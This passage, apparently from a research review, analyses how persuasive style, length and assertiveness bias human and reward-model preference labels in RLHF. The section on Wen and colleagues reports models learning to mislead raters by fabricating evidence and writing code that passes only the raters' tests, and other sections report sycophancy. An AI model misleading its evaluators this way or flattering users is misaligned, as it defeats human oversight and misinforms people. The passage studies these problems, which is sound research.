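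Attention checks are not a very good measure of attention. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) reanalyzes a survey that gave each respondent four checks and finds only modest correlations between the results. Inattentive people sometimes pass by luck, and attentive people sometimes fail because they misread the instructions.

Golden questions, which developers mix into the work to decide which raters to pay or keep, are closer to real labels. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* proposes choosing pairs with a highly certain preference. This helps catch careless raters, which is the paper's purpose, but it excludes most pairs where a persuasive wrong answer could win. If the certainty comes from earlier votes, it could also include pairs that all the earlier raters got wrong.

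*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) used attention tests, asked for a written reason with 28% of the preference labels in the main phase, and removed more than 350 raters for repeated failures. These strict standards probably caught a lot of carelessness. But given Wu's choice-blindness experiment, a plausible written reason is weak evidence that the rater checked the facts.

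To catch persuasion, a gold item needs a wrong answer that a reasonable person might believe, which makes it much harder to pass. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, so they did better than chance but missed more than half the errors.

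### How raters do on hard items

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, come closest to a gold-label test with real preference labels. They had a language model write two long factual answers to each prompt, then added factual errors to one of them by hand. Three raters labeled every pair. On average, they called 18% of the pairs ties and picked the answer without the added errors in 76.83% of the rest. If coin flips settled the ties, about 28% of the labels would be wrong.

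Findeis and colleagues suggest that a rater comparing many factual claims may miss the false one and fall back on writing style. That is plausible, but a single error rate can't confirm it. The same model wrote both answers, so their styles were probably similar, and the raters' 23% error rate may mostly reflect how hard the errors were to spot. The dataset could test for persuasion if someone rated how convincing the two answers in each pair were, then split the raters' errors by whether the false answer was the more convincing one.

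*Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports a larger error rate, with the same limitation. Students judged language models' answers to questions about digital logic circuits. On seven questions for which no model matched the official solution, 68% of the students' judgments called a wrong answer correct. The paper attributes this to the models' plausible explanations. That may be right, but there were no correct model answers to those questions for comparison, so an inability to check the circuits would also explain the result.

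In one condition of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a language model argued for an assigned statement about an unfamiliar technology, with assignments balanced between the true statement and the false one. The researchers describe this as a simulation of the signal that RLHF gets from raters. Participants' accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.25% before the conversation to 48.75% after it.

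This result doesn't rule out that the model influenced participants. A participant who believed everything it said would be right half the time, and so would one who ignored it and guessed. Distinguishing the two requires comparing accuracy when the model argued for the truth with accuracy when it argued against it. When two copies of the model argued opposite sides in front of other participants, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Those participants could evidently use the content of the arguments once both answers had an advocate.

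Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, measured how much a language model influenced people when it was right and when it was wrong. They gave 192 people four hard questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants could consult the model and knew that it was usually but not always right. For each person, the model's initial guess was right on exactly three of the four questions. The log-odds that participants assigned to that guess rose by 1.51 when it was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong.

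We can split these figures in the same way as the error rates in the worked example. Participants moved about 1.16 toward the model's guess regardless of whether it was right, and about 0.36 toward the truth. The larger shift is reasonable for someone who can't check anything, since advice that is right three times out of four justifies a shift of ln 3 = 1.10. But the resulting mistakes all favor the model's guess. Participants answered only 72 of the 192 questions (37.5%) correctly when the guess was wrong, compared with about 82% when it was right. Their overall accuracy was 71%, slightly below the model's 75%.

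People in this experiment deferred to a source they had reason to trust, which is not quite the same as preferring confident prose. A rater comparing two anonymous answers doesn't know how reliable either source has been in the past.

### Where gold labels come from

This check is only as reliable as its gold labels. For code, developers can get those labels by running the program against tests. Findeis and colleagues paired reference solutions to 310 competition-level programming problems with failed attempts by GPT-4. Passing the tests shows only that a program works on the cases they cover, and *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) points out that people's preferences about code also depend on readability, maintainability, efficiency and the user interface. A rater who prefers a clean program with a bug to a messy one that works has made an error only if the instructions put correctness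 first.

Math problems and exam questions have reference answers, which are easy to use but sometimes wrong. Selecting hard questions raises the share with wrong reference answers, because a good model will be marked as failing a problem when the answer key is wrong. For another of their datasets, Findeis and colleagues kept 116 grade-school math problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, and they examined whether the problems were valid.

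When no test or answer key exists, developers turn to experts with more time, but experts disagree too. For *BigCodeArena* (2025), two programmers with more than five years' experience relabeled 470 comparisons of code written by language models. They ran every program and had ten minutes for each vote. One agreed with the original raters on 80.4% of the comparisons and the other on 86.0%, and they agreed with each other on 83.2%. If the two were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, the formula in the previous section implies that each was right about 91% of the time. Some of the disagreement was probably legitimate, because the votes reflected preferences as well as correctness.

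Random mistakes in the gold labels do little harm to this test. If 9% of the gold labels in the worked example were wrong at random, the two error rates would rise from 35% and 15% to 39.5% and 19.5%, and the difference would still be 20 points. When the two kinds of pairs are equally common, the difference depends only on how often raters choose the more convincing answer. In the example they did so on 240 of 400 pairs, and gold-label mistakes don't change that count.

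Mistakes that the experts share with the raters are much worse. Suppose 40 of the 70 convincing wrong answers that fooled the raters also fooled the experts, who made no other errors. Those 40 pairs would move into the group in which the "right" answer is more convincing, and the raters' labels on them would count as correct. The error rates would become 30 out of 160 (19%) and 30 out of 240 (12.5%). The measured difference would fall from 20 points to about 6, with an interval that includes zero. A gold-label test that relies on persuadable experts would tend to miss the raters' bias.

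Extra time helps against this only if people use it to look for errors. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants researched a language model's long answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) followed a small group of evaluators through three rounds of judging answers. They kept treating dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible. It is better for experts to work out the correct answer from primary sources before they read either candidate, so that neither can persuade them first.

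Even a perfect set of gold labels covers only questions with checkable answers, and much of what people ask language models isn't checkable. The bias could be larger on the uncheckable questions, because a rater who can't check the content has little besides style to go on. It could also be smaller, or mean something different, where clarity and tone are part of what the user wants. A developer can get some idea by measuring b separately on easy and hard gold questions to see whether it grows as checking gets harder, but applying the result to questions nobody can check remains an assumption.

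### Wrong answers before and after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether RLHF makes a language model's wrong answers harder to spot. People judged answers from the same model before and after RLHF, and their judgments were checked against gold labels. They marked single answers as correct or incorrect, so these are not preference labels, but preference labels can be checked in the same way.

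In the reading task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, roughly 15 minutes of reading, but raters had three minutes. The gold labels came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. In the programming task, raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests on it. A program counted as correct if it passed all the unit tests for its problem, an average of 34.

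The raters had experience and earned more money for correct judgments. The 35 people in the reading task were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the ten in the programming task were students who knew Python. After a training phase, the researchers had dismissed some candidates, including people who blindly agreed with the model, so the screening here did use persuasive wrong answers.

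Wen and colleagues then measured the false-approval rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted as correct. They trained two versions of the reading model, one with a reward model built from judgments on the same task and the other with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes.

| Task and source of reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | +24.1 |
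| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | +23.5 |
| Programming, two simplest unit tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +18.3 |

The models barely became more accurate, although raters approved their answers more often. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because raters used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the later programs. The error rate rose for between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setup, so a few gullible people weren't responsible. When the researchers trained the models on actual correctness instead, false approvals rose far less.

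The answers suggest what changed after training. The reading model made up more believable evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong choices. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests raters tried.

Other researchers trying to build on this work later re-examined the code and found problems with the training. In the reading task, the reward model did not receive the passage, so it could not check whether an answer was correct and could only reward arguments that sounded right. The model being trained did receive a passage, but the code cut it so short that 86–88% of the excerpts lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly and could raise its score only by making its arguments more convincing. The code also truncated about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task.

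The re-examiners reran one of the three setups, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from about 49% to over 70%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they hid the passage from the reward model and cut the excerpts short again, but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model failed to learn the task, but changing the model or prompts also mattered. The re-examiners did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often raters would approve the corrected model's wrong answers.

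Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the reward model by design. Real raters can't check a long article in a few minutes, and withholding the passage from the reward model simulates this limit. They still call the result unintended because they neither prompted the model to deceive anyone nor rewarded it for deception, but they accept that people can disagree about where to draw the line. They also said that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs. The researchers who re-examined the work objected that the paper didn't mention these choices, and that a developer would normally treat them as bugs.

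The re-examiners dispute the training, but they accept that optimizing for human approval can create an incentive to mislead. The reading results are now weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading answers, and the programming results are uncertain because nobody has rerun them with fixes. The evidence about human judgment is stronger because it doesn't depend on why the models wrote as they did. Raters who were paid to be right accepted about two thirds of the wrong reading answers from the trained models, compared with fewer than half before training.

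## Changing how an answer sounds while holding its content fixed

The gold-label test compares pairs that may differ in difficulty as well as style. To remove differences in difficulty, an experimenter can write a plain and a convincing version of one answer, with the same claims in both, and randomly assign each rater one version. Both versions answer the same question, and random assignment spreads careless raters evenly between them. Apart from sampling error, any difference in how often raters choose each version is therefore an effect of style. A rewrite that changes one feature and is intended to leave the rest unchanged is called a controlled perturbation.

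### Four versions of an answer

To weigh style against correctness, the experimenter needs a right and a wrong answer to each question, with a plain and a convincing version of both. Suppose raters compare each of the four versions with the same plain, half-right answer (a quality of 0.5 in the label model). The table shows how often they would prefer each version to that answer under three assumptions.

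| Version | Noise only | Persuasion bias | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, plain | 62% | 73% | 73% |
| Right, convincing | 62% | 88% | 73% |
| Wrong, plain | 38% | 27% | 27% |
| Wrong, convincing | 38% | 50% | 50% |

The noisy raters have a = 1 and b = 0. The biased raters have a = 2 and b = 1, and a convincing style helps right and wrong answers alike. Masking is an interaction: the effect of style depends on whether the answer is right. Here fluent prose hides errors, which adds one unit to wrong answers and nothing to right ones.

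An experiment that used only wrong answers could not separate bias from masking, because the bottom two rows are the same for both. The distinction matters because a rater who likes confident prose needs to discount it, while one who misses errors in it needs help finding them.

Interactions are easier to see in log-odds than in percentages. In the bias column, the convincing style adds 15 percentage points to right answers and 23 to wrong ones, although the effect is one unit of log-odds in both cases. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues described earlier, explanations raised the log-odds of agreement by 0.56 for right answers and 0.29 for wrong ones. This is the reverse of masking and suggests that the explanations contained some useful information.

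A cheaper design shows raters the plain and convincing versions of one answer side by side. The two versions are equal in quality, so the log-odds of choosing the convincing one give b. But this design doesn't measure a, which is needed to tell whether the preference is strong enough to make a wrong answer win. Choosing the better-sounding of two equally correct answers is also harmless. And when style is the only difference, raters may give it more weight than they normally would.

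With either design, an experimenter needs about 385 independent labels per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in how often a version wins. Collecting that many labels is easier than writing two versions with the same content.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, the founding study of assertiveness in human judgments of model output, had five language models summarize news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. Some prompts included a hidden instruction to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain" or to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Others included an instruction to use simple or complex language, and the baseline prompts had no added instruction.

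Separate groups of crowd raters then judged the 1,500 answers. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked specific kinds of error, and a third rated how assertive and complex each answer was. The raters never saw the instructions. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 of the answers for each kind of error themselves. The table shows how often the crowd raters and the researchers found a factual error, excluding refusals.

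| Hidden instruction | Crowd raters | Researchers | Raters' rate as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Be unassertive | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The crowd raters found the most errors where the researchers found the fewest. Even if every error they marked was real, the raters caught at most about one in eleven errors in assertive answers. They were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but their pay works out to less than three minutes' work per pair of answers. Raters and researchers also showed opposite patterns for inconsistency, where an answer misstates information from the prompt. Raters marked it in 8.5% of unassertive answers and 2.6% of assertive ones, while the researchers marked it in 14.6% and 19.3%.

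Complex language, another sign of expertise, had no such effect. Raters marked factual errors in 5.1% of the simple answers and 4.4% of the complex ones, and the researchers also found fewer errors in the complex answers.

The 97% pass rate on attention checks mentioned earlier comes from a separate experiment without the tone instructions, in which some answers belonged to a different prompt. Raters in that experiment agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind of error, with a Gwet's AC1 of 0.64, compared with 0.94 for refusals. They also marked the mismatched answers as less factual, although they were told to judge facts regardless of the request. A poor overall impression seems to have made them judge the facts more harshly, and an assertive tone could make raters more lenient.

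The researchers used the most common of four judgments for each answer, which probably makes the raters look worse. If each rater independently caught 30% of the errors, a vote of four would catch only about 22%, even if each tie counted as half a catch.

The study has two larger limits. First, the researchers themselves supplied the true error rates, and they had a hypothesis about the outcome and admit that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. Second, the study's percentages are consistent with samples of only about 50 to 60 answers per tone. The raters' error rate was below the researchers' by 5.4 points for unassertive answers and 22.3 points for assertive ones, and the 16.9-point difference between those gaps has a 95% interval of very roughly 2 to 32 points.

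Second, the models wrote a new answer under each instruction, so the content changed along with the tone. Unassertive answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The unassertive instruction also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and excluding refusals leaves a different set of prompts for each tone. Comparing the raters with the researchers on each tone is therefore better than comparing the raters' figures across tones. But errors may be harder to find in a long, assertive answer, so this comparison can't fully separate the effect of an assertive voice from the effect of a more difficult text.

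The error marks aren't preference labels, though the quality scores are close to them. Assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. Raters may reward assertiveness, or good answers may also tend to sound assertive, and the study doesn't establish which explanation is right.

### Length against correctness

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, used a design closer to the full two-by-two, with length in place of assertiveness. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, and the researchers edited those that didn't fit the plan. The versions varied in factual errors, spelling and grammar, and length (about 100 or 50 words). Raters compared them in pairs. The results are Elo ratings, which work like Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale, where a 400-point difference corresponds to odds of ten to one.

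| Version | Crowd raters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major errors, short | 937 | 832 |

The crowd raters put long answers with several major errors 55 points above short correct ones, which means the long wrong answer would win about 58% of the time. The experts, who held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, would choose the short correct answer 69% of the time.

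We can convert these ratings into the coefficients of the label model by averaging each effect over the other factor. In log-odds, the coefficients for correctness and length are 0.28 and 0.60 for the crowd, and 1.34 and 0.56 for the experts. The two groups therefore gave length about the same weight, and the experts did better because they gave correctness almost five times as much weight as the crowd did. An overall error rate would have shown that the experts were more accurate, but not that they favored length about as much as the crowd.

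These estimates are rough, especially for the experts, who judged only 200 comparisons. Length also partly reflects content here, because a correct 100-word answer usually contains more information than a correct 50-word one. Wu and Aji note that the judging criteria included the level of detail, so part of the 0.60 reflects quality by the standard the raters were supposed to apply. In both groups, length helped correct answers more than wrong ones, which is what we would expect if the added detail was useful and the opposite of what we would expect if length masked errors.

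### Removing the side effects of a rewrite

Having a language model edit a finished answer keeps more of the content than generating a new one, but the edit usually changes more than the experimenter asked for. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), human raters compared scientific texts with versions improved by a language model. They tended to prefer the rewrites, most strongly for clarity and excitement, though they split on which were more trustworthy. If an experimenter compares original answers with confident rewrites, some of the rewrites' advantage may come from this general polish rather than the added confidence.

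*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) removes this advantage by rewriting the answer twice. A model first rewrites the answer to change the target feature, then rewrites the result to change the feature back. The method compares these two rewrites and ignores the original. Since the model has polished both, the effect of the polish cancels out.

They demonstrate this by testing whether a reward model scores film reviews differently when they start with a vowel, which shouldn't matter. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. When the editor changed the opening, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this single rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. When the editor restored the vowel, the typos stayed fixed and the score remained at −5.6, so comparing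 the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased if the side effects of a rewrite don't depend on its direction and add to the score without interacting with the target feature. An editor that always corrects typos meets the first assumption, but one that adds facts when lengthening an answer and deletes them when shortening it violates it. On several leading reward models, the researchers found much smaller effects of length than they got by simply comparing long and short answers. They tested the method only on automatic scorers, but the same cancellation should work for the log-odds of human choices under the same assumptions.

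Assertiveness is hard to vary with this method because hedges are part of what an answer claims. Changing "may cause" to "causes" makes a sentence sound more confident, but it can also make a true statement false. The second rewrite may then add a different hedge from the original. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), a study of how language models distort certainty when they rewrite, asked people which of two wordings of a scientific finding sounded more confident. A person wrote one, and a model wrote the other after being told to paraphrase the first or make it suitable for a journal. The model was not asked to change how certain the finding sounded.

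An experimenter can reduce the problem by leaving the factual sentences alone and changing only the framing, for example from "I think the answer is" to "The answer is clearly". A separate group should still check that both versions in each pair make the same claims, and another should confirm that one version sounds more convincing.

### Where people and models differ

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the double rewrite to compare people's judgments with models' judgments on the same pairs of answers. It studied five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o produced 100 pairs in which one answer had more of the feature than the other. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowd raters judged every feature except vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves because the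 questions needed specialist knowledge.

The researchers also tested four reward models and three general language models, acting as judges, on the same pairs. The reward models preferred the longer answer 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. The reward models preferred the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. Both people and reward models strongly preferred lists. People chose the sycophantic answer about half the time, and the reward models chose it no more often than people did, but the language-model judges chose it 75–85% of the time.

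Reward models prefer longer answers even on pairs where most people prefer shorter ones, so they are not simply copying raters' biases. Some of the bias must arise after the labeling, or from features that occur together in the labeled answers. In 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, the chosen answer was the structured one in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer was structured, and the one with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one used jargon. Yet people rejected jargon in about four fifths of the controlled pairs. Perhaps technical words often accompany detailed, competent answers in ordinary data, and the models learned to reward the words themselves. The language-model judges are an even clearer case, because they favored flattery far more strongly than the people who judged the same answers.

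Raters may still have caused some of these biases. The people in the experiment were not the ones who labeled the training data. They also saw each answer next to a padded copy, which makes padding obvious, whereas a rater comparing two independently written answers may mistake length for thoroughness. For jargon, the second rewrite replaced technical terms with simple words for non-experts, so the result may partly reflect a preference for unusually simple text. People also strongly preferred lists, and a reward model could have learned that preference directly from them.

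The human result for sycophancy is also less informative than it looks. Bharadwaj and colleagues measure agreement by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Three raters choosing at random would average 75% on this measure. Agreement was 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length, compared with 80.7% for structure. A 50% preference with chance-level agreement could mean that raters barely cared about the flattery, or that some liked it and others disliked it. With only 85 usable pairs, the true preference rate could also be about 11 points higher or lower.

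Noise in the human votes also affects the study's main measure, the share of pairs on which a model disagrees with the human majority. This averaged 39.4% for the reward models. If people voted at random, even an ideal model would disagree with their majority half the time. The difference between people's and models' overall preference rates is better evidence of bias, because random votes would pull the human rate toward 50% rather than to 21% or 34%.

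To correct the models, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and rewrote the rejected answer to include it. They kept the original chosen answer as the winner, so the pairs trained the models not to score an answer higher for having the feature. After training on 500 to 1,000 such examples per feature, the reward models' rate of disagreement with people fell by 22.7 points for vagueness and 17.0 for jargon. It fell by only 3.4 points for length, with an interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0. Disagreement rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, which the models had not overvalued before the training. Scores on a general test of reward models barely changed.

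### Tests on models that include assertiveness

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that covers 12 biases and applies only to models. It starts from pairs of answers with human preference labels. To test for assertiveness bias, a language model makes the preferred answer less assertive and the rejected one more assertive. A stronger model then removes pairs in which the rewrite seems to have changed which answer is better, leaving 351 pairs. The benchmark measures how many of a judge's originally correct choices become wrong after the rewrite.

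For assertiveness, that share was 5.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 35.3% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 68.4% for Prometheus, a model trained specifically for judging. The seven reward models ranged from 6.3% to 28.1%. None of these is a current frontier model, so the spread between models is more informative than the individual percentages.

A judge's verdict can change for reasons unrelated to bias, and this measure counts any change from right to wrong. Zhou and colleagues therefore also counted changes from wrong to right, pooled over all the biases that applied to each judge. If the rewrite had no systematic effect, the two counts should be about equal, and McNemar's test checks whether they differ by more than would be expected by chance.

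| Judge | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1,087 | 118 | 21.5 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 384 | 291 | 2.1 points |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 288 | 243 | 1.5 points |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's changes were overwhelmingly in the direction of the bias. For the Skywork reward model, 11.4% of correct choices became wrong, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.056), so most of those changes look like instability. The net figures may still understate the bias, because the filter removed pairs in which the rewrite led the stronger model to choose wrongly, which are likely to be among the most misleading.

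An experimenter could apply the same two counts to human raters by comparing one group's majority choices on the original pairs with another group's on the rewritten pairs. Zhou and colleagues didn't do this. Their only human participants were two doctoral students, who checked 100 of the benchmark's rewritten pairs and found that 97% kept the original order of quality. That check supports the validity of the rewrites but doesn't measure how assertiveness affects people.

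Small details of a perturbation can change the result. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) showed models the same factual answer with and without a bullet point and asked which was more faithful. The measured preference depended on the length of the text after the bullet. The two versions also appeared in a fixed order, so a habit of picking the first or second answer could be mistaken for a formatting preference. Experimenters should randomize the order and test each style change on answers of different lengths.

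### Recent experiments on people

Experiments on advice from AI systems give a better idea of how style affects people, although participants usually judge one answer at a time. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) fixed a model's answer to each question and varied the explanation, crossing three levels of confident wording with three lengths. People then estimated the chance that the answer was correct. Both factors affected their estimates, and longer explanations raised them even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

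*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar effect on people's confidence in their own decisions. When participants saw an AI system's explanation after its answer, their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81, while their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%. In contrast, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that confidence was no different whichever kind of explanation participants saw, or if they saw none. Their confidence was about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale when the system's certainty was high. Explanations evidently don't always persuade, and their content probably matters more than their presence.

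In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied both the correctness of advice and how it was presented. Participants answered reasoning questions, then received advice and could change their answers. In one experiment, conversations with a language model were substantially more persuasive than bare statements of the recommended answer. Among participants who got no feedback on their answers, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time.

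Across the four experiments, arguing for the truth helped only when participants were already very confident in their first answer. For everyone else, persuasion worked about as well for wrong answers as for right ones, which resembles the bias column in the first table more than the masking column. Flattery was the tactic most associated with success, but the researchers did not assign it at random, so this is only a correlation. Conversations also include arguments that bare statements lack, so the two differ in more than tone.

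Confidence can also fail to persuade. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether statements were deceptive after seeing an AI system's verdict. When a low-accuracy system called a statement deceptive, the average gap between its verdict and people's judgments grew from about 6 points for an indecisive verdict to 39.5 for a very confident one. Some of this growth is automatic, because a more extreme verdict leaves more room to fall short of it. But the gap was only 22.6 points when the system was very confident that a statement was truthful. People seem to resist a confident accusation more than a confident reassurance, so b may vary with the topic and even with what the answer says.

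The cleanest way to hold content fixed is to leave the text unchanged and vary only the information shown with it. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) independently varied whether a comment contained a logical fallacy and whether a label attributed it to a person, an AI system or both. The labels biased people's judgments of the fallacies more than they biased language models' judgments. This method works for cues outside the answer, such as a source's name, but not for tone or fluency, which depend on the wording. None of these experiments on people collects preference labels while independently varying correctness and confident tone, so the size of b relative to a for assertiveness is still unknown.

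## Estimating the bias from existing preference data

Experiments with new raters are slow and expensive, but large sets of preference labels already exist. The labeled answers differ in confidence, length and correctness, so a developer can try to estimate persuasion bias by statistical adjustment instead of random assignment, although the results are easier to misread.

### Regressing the label on the differences

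The developer scores both answers in every pair for correctness and for features that might sway a rater. A logistic regression then finds the weights that best predict the labels:

log-odds of preferring answer 1 = a × Δcorrectness + b₁ × Δconfidence + b₂ × Δlength + b₃ × Δformatting + b₄ × Δagreement with the user

Each Δ is answer 1's score minus answer 2's. This is the label model from the first section, with convincingness split into features that a person or a program can score.

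Suppose every score is 0 or 1, and the regression gives a = 1.2 for correctness and b₁ = 0.4 for confidence. If two answers differ only in confidence, the confident one wins with odds of e^0.4 = 1.49 to 1, or about 60% of the time. If they differ only in correctness, the correct one wins with odds of 3.3 to 1, or 77% of the time. A confident wrong answer beats a confident correct one 23% of the time and a hedged correct one 31% of the time.

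### What raters rewarded in Anthropic's data

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) applied this method to 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness, writing quality and closeness to the user's beliefs. Each comparison became +1, 0 or −1 in the regression.

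No single feature moved an answer's chance of being preferred more than about 6 percentage points from 50%. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest features, even with truthfulness in the regression. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. Matching the user's beliefs remained among the strongest when the analysis was repeated with a sixth of the data removed and with one feature hidden at a time, though assertiveness sometimes had a larger effect.

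The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. That is impressive for 23 crude features, but it doesn't show that any one coefficient is right. When two features usually occur together, the regression can move weight from one to the other and predict almost equally well. For this reason, the researchers combined agreement with the user's stated beliefs and agreement with the user's implied beliefs into a single feature.

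The researchers also tested the preference directly, with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, a language model wrote a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and another that corrected the user and explained why. To make the agreeing answers as convincing as possible, they used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 drafts. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less often on the harder misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher for 45% of the hardest ones.

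"Hardest" here means the statements that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. Some are debatable, such as the claims that learning foreign languages improves critical thinking and that the keto diet is safe and effective for weight loss. A rater who preferred the answer agreeing with one of those claims may not have been fooled.

### When agreeing with the user is correct

A preference for agreement isn't necessarily a bias, because the user may be right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how much each answer agreed with it. The model's judgments of inappropriate agreement matched human judgments on 92% of 299 examples.

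Each gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the more agreeable answer was preferred, minus the share in which the less agreeable one was. The Community Alignment dataset has raters from five countries.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, all pairs | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
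| More agreeable answer's win rate, ties in agreeableness excluded | 59% | 59% | 52% |

In HH-RLHF, much of the preference for agreement occurs where agreement is appropriate, so part of the effect that Sharma and colleagues measured probably reflects quality. Chatbot Arena looks worse because its voters rewarded agreement most where the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. However, these gaps aren't adjusted for length or writing quality, and some of the smaller groups may contain little more than 100 pairs, so a single figure could be off by over ten points.

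### Style on public leaderboards

The public Arena leaderboard uses regression for a different purpose, which is to rank models without rewarding them for style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that ran the leaderboard at the time, describes the method. Each model has a strength, as in ordinary Bradley–Terry, and the regression adds terms for differences in style:

log-odds that model A beats model B = strength of A − strength of B + Σ γ × style difference

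The length difference is (length A − length B) / (length A + length B), which the researchers then normalize. Dividing by the sum makes the difference between 40 and 20 tokens large and the difference between 520 and 500 tiny. The coefficients were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text, so a one-unit increase in the normalized length difference raised the odds of winning by 28%. With all four terms in the regression, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

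*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later added emoji and tone, as classified by a Gemini model. Length still had the largest coefficient, at 0.238, compared with +0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load.

Neither Arena regression includes a measure of an answer's correctness or confidence. The strength term stands in for quality, but it is an average over all of a model's answers. If a model writes more on the questions it handles best, those longer answers are also better than its average, and the estimated effect of length includes the effect of their higher quality.

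Style effects also vary with the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, its staff left the search leaderboard unadjusted in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026 they added terms for two biases in votes from a new source, where voters favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been using.

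### Unmeasured quality

The main weakness of all these regressions is that style is confounded with quality, because convincing answers are often better. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that reasons step by step, which is longer than a bare answer and also more likely to be right. If the regression doesn't control for correctness, it attributes the effect of correctness to style.

To see how large the error can be, suppose exactly one answer in each pair is right and exactly one sounds confident. The confident answer is the right one in 70% of pairs. The raters care about correctness (a = 2) and ignore confidence (b = 0), so they choose the right answer 88% of the time.

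The confident answer then wins 0.7 × 88% + 0.3 × 12% = 65% of the time. A regression without a correctness score would estimate a persuasion bias of 0.63, although the raters have none.

Adding a correctness score helps less than one might expect. The table shows what the regression would find if the score had random errors.

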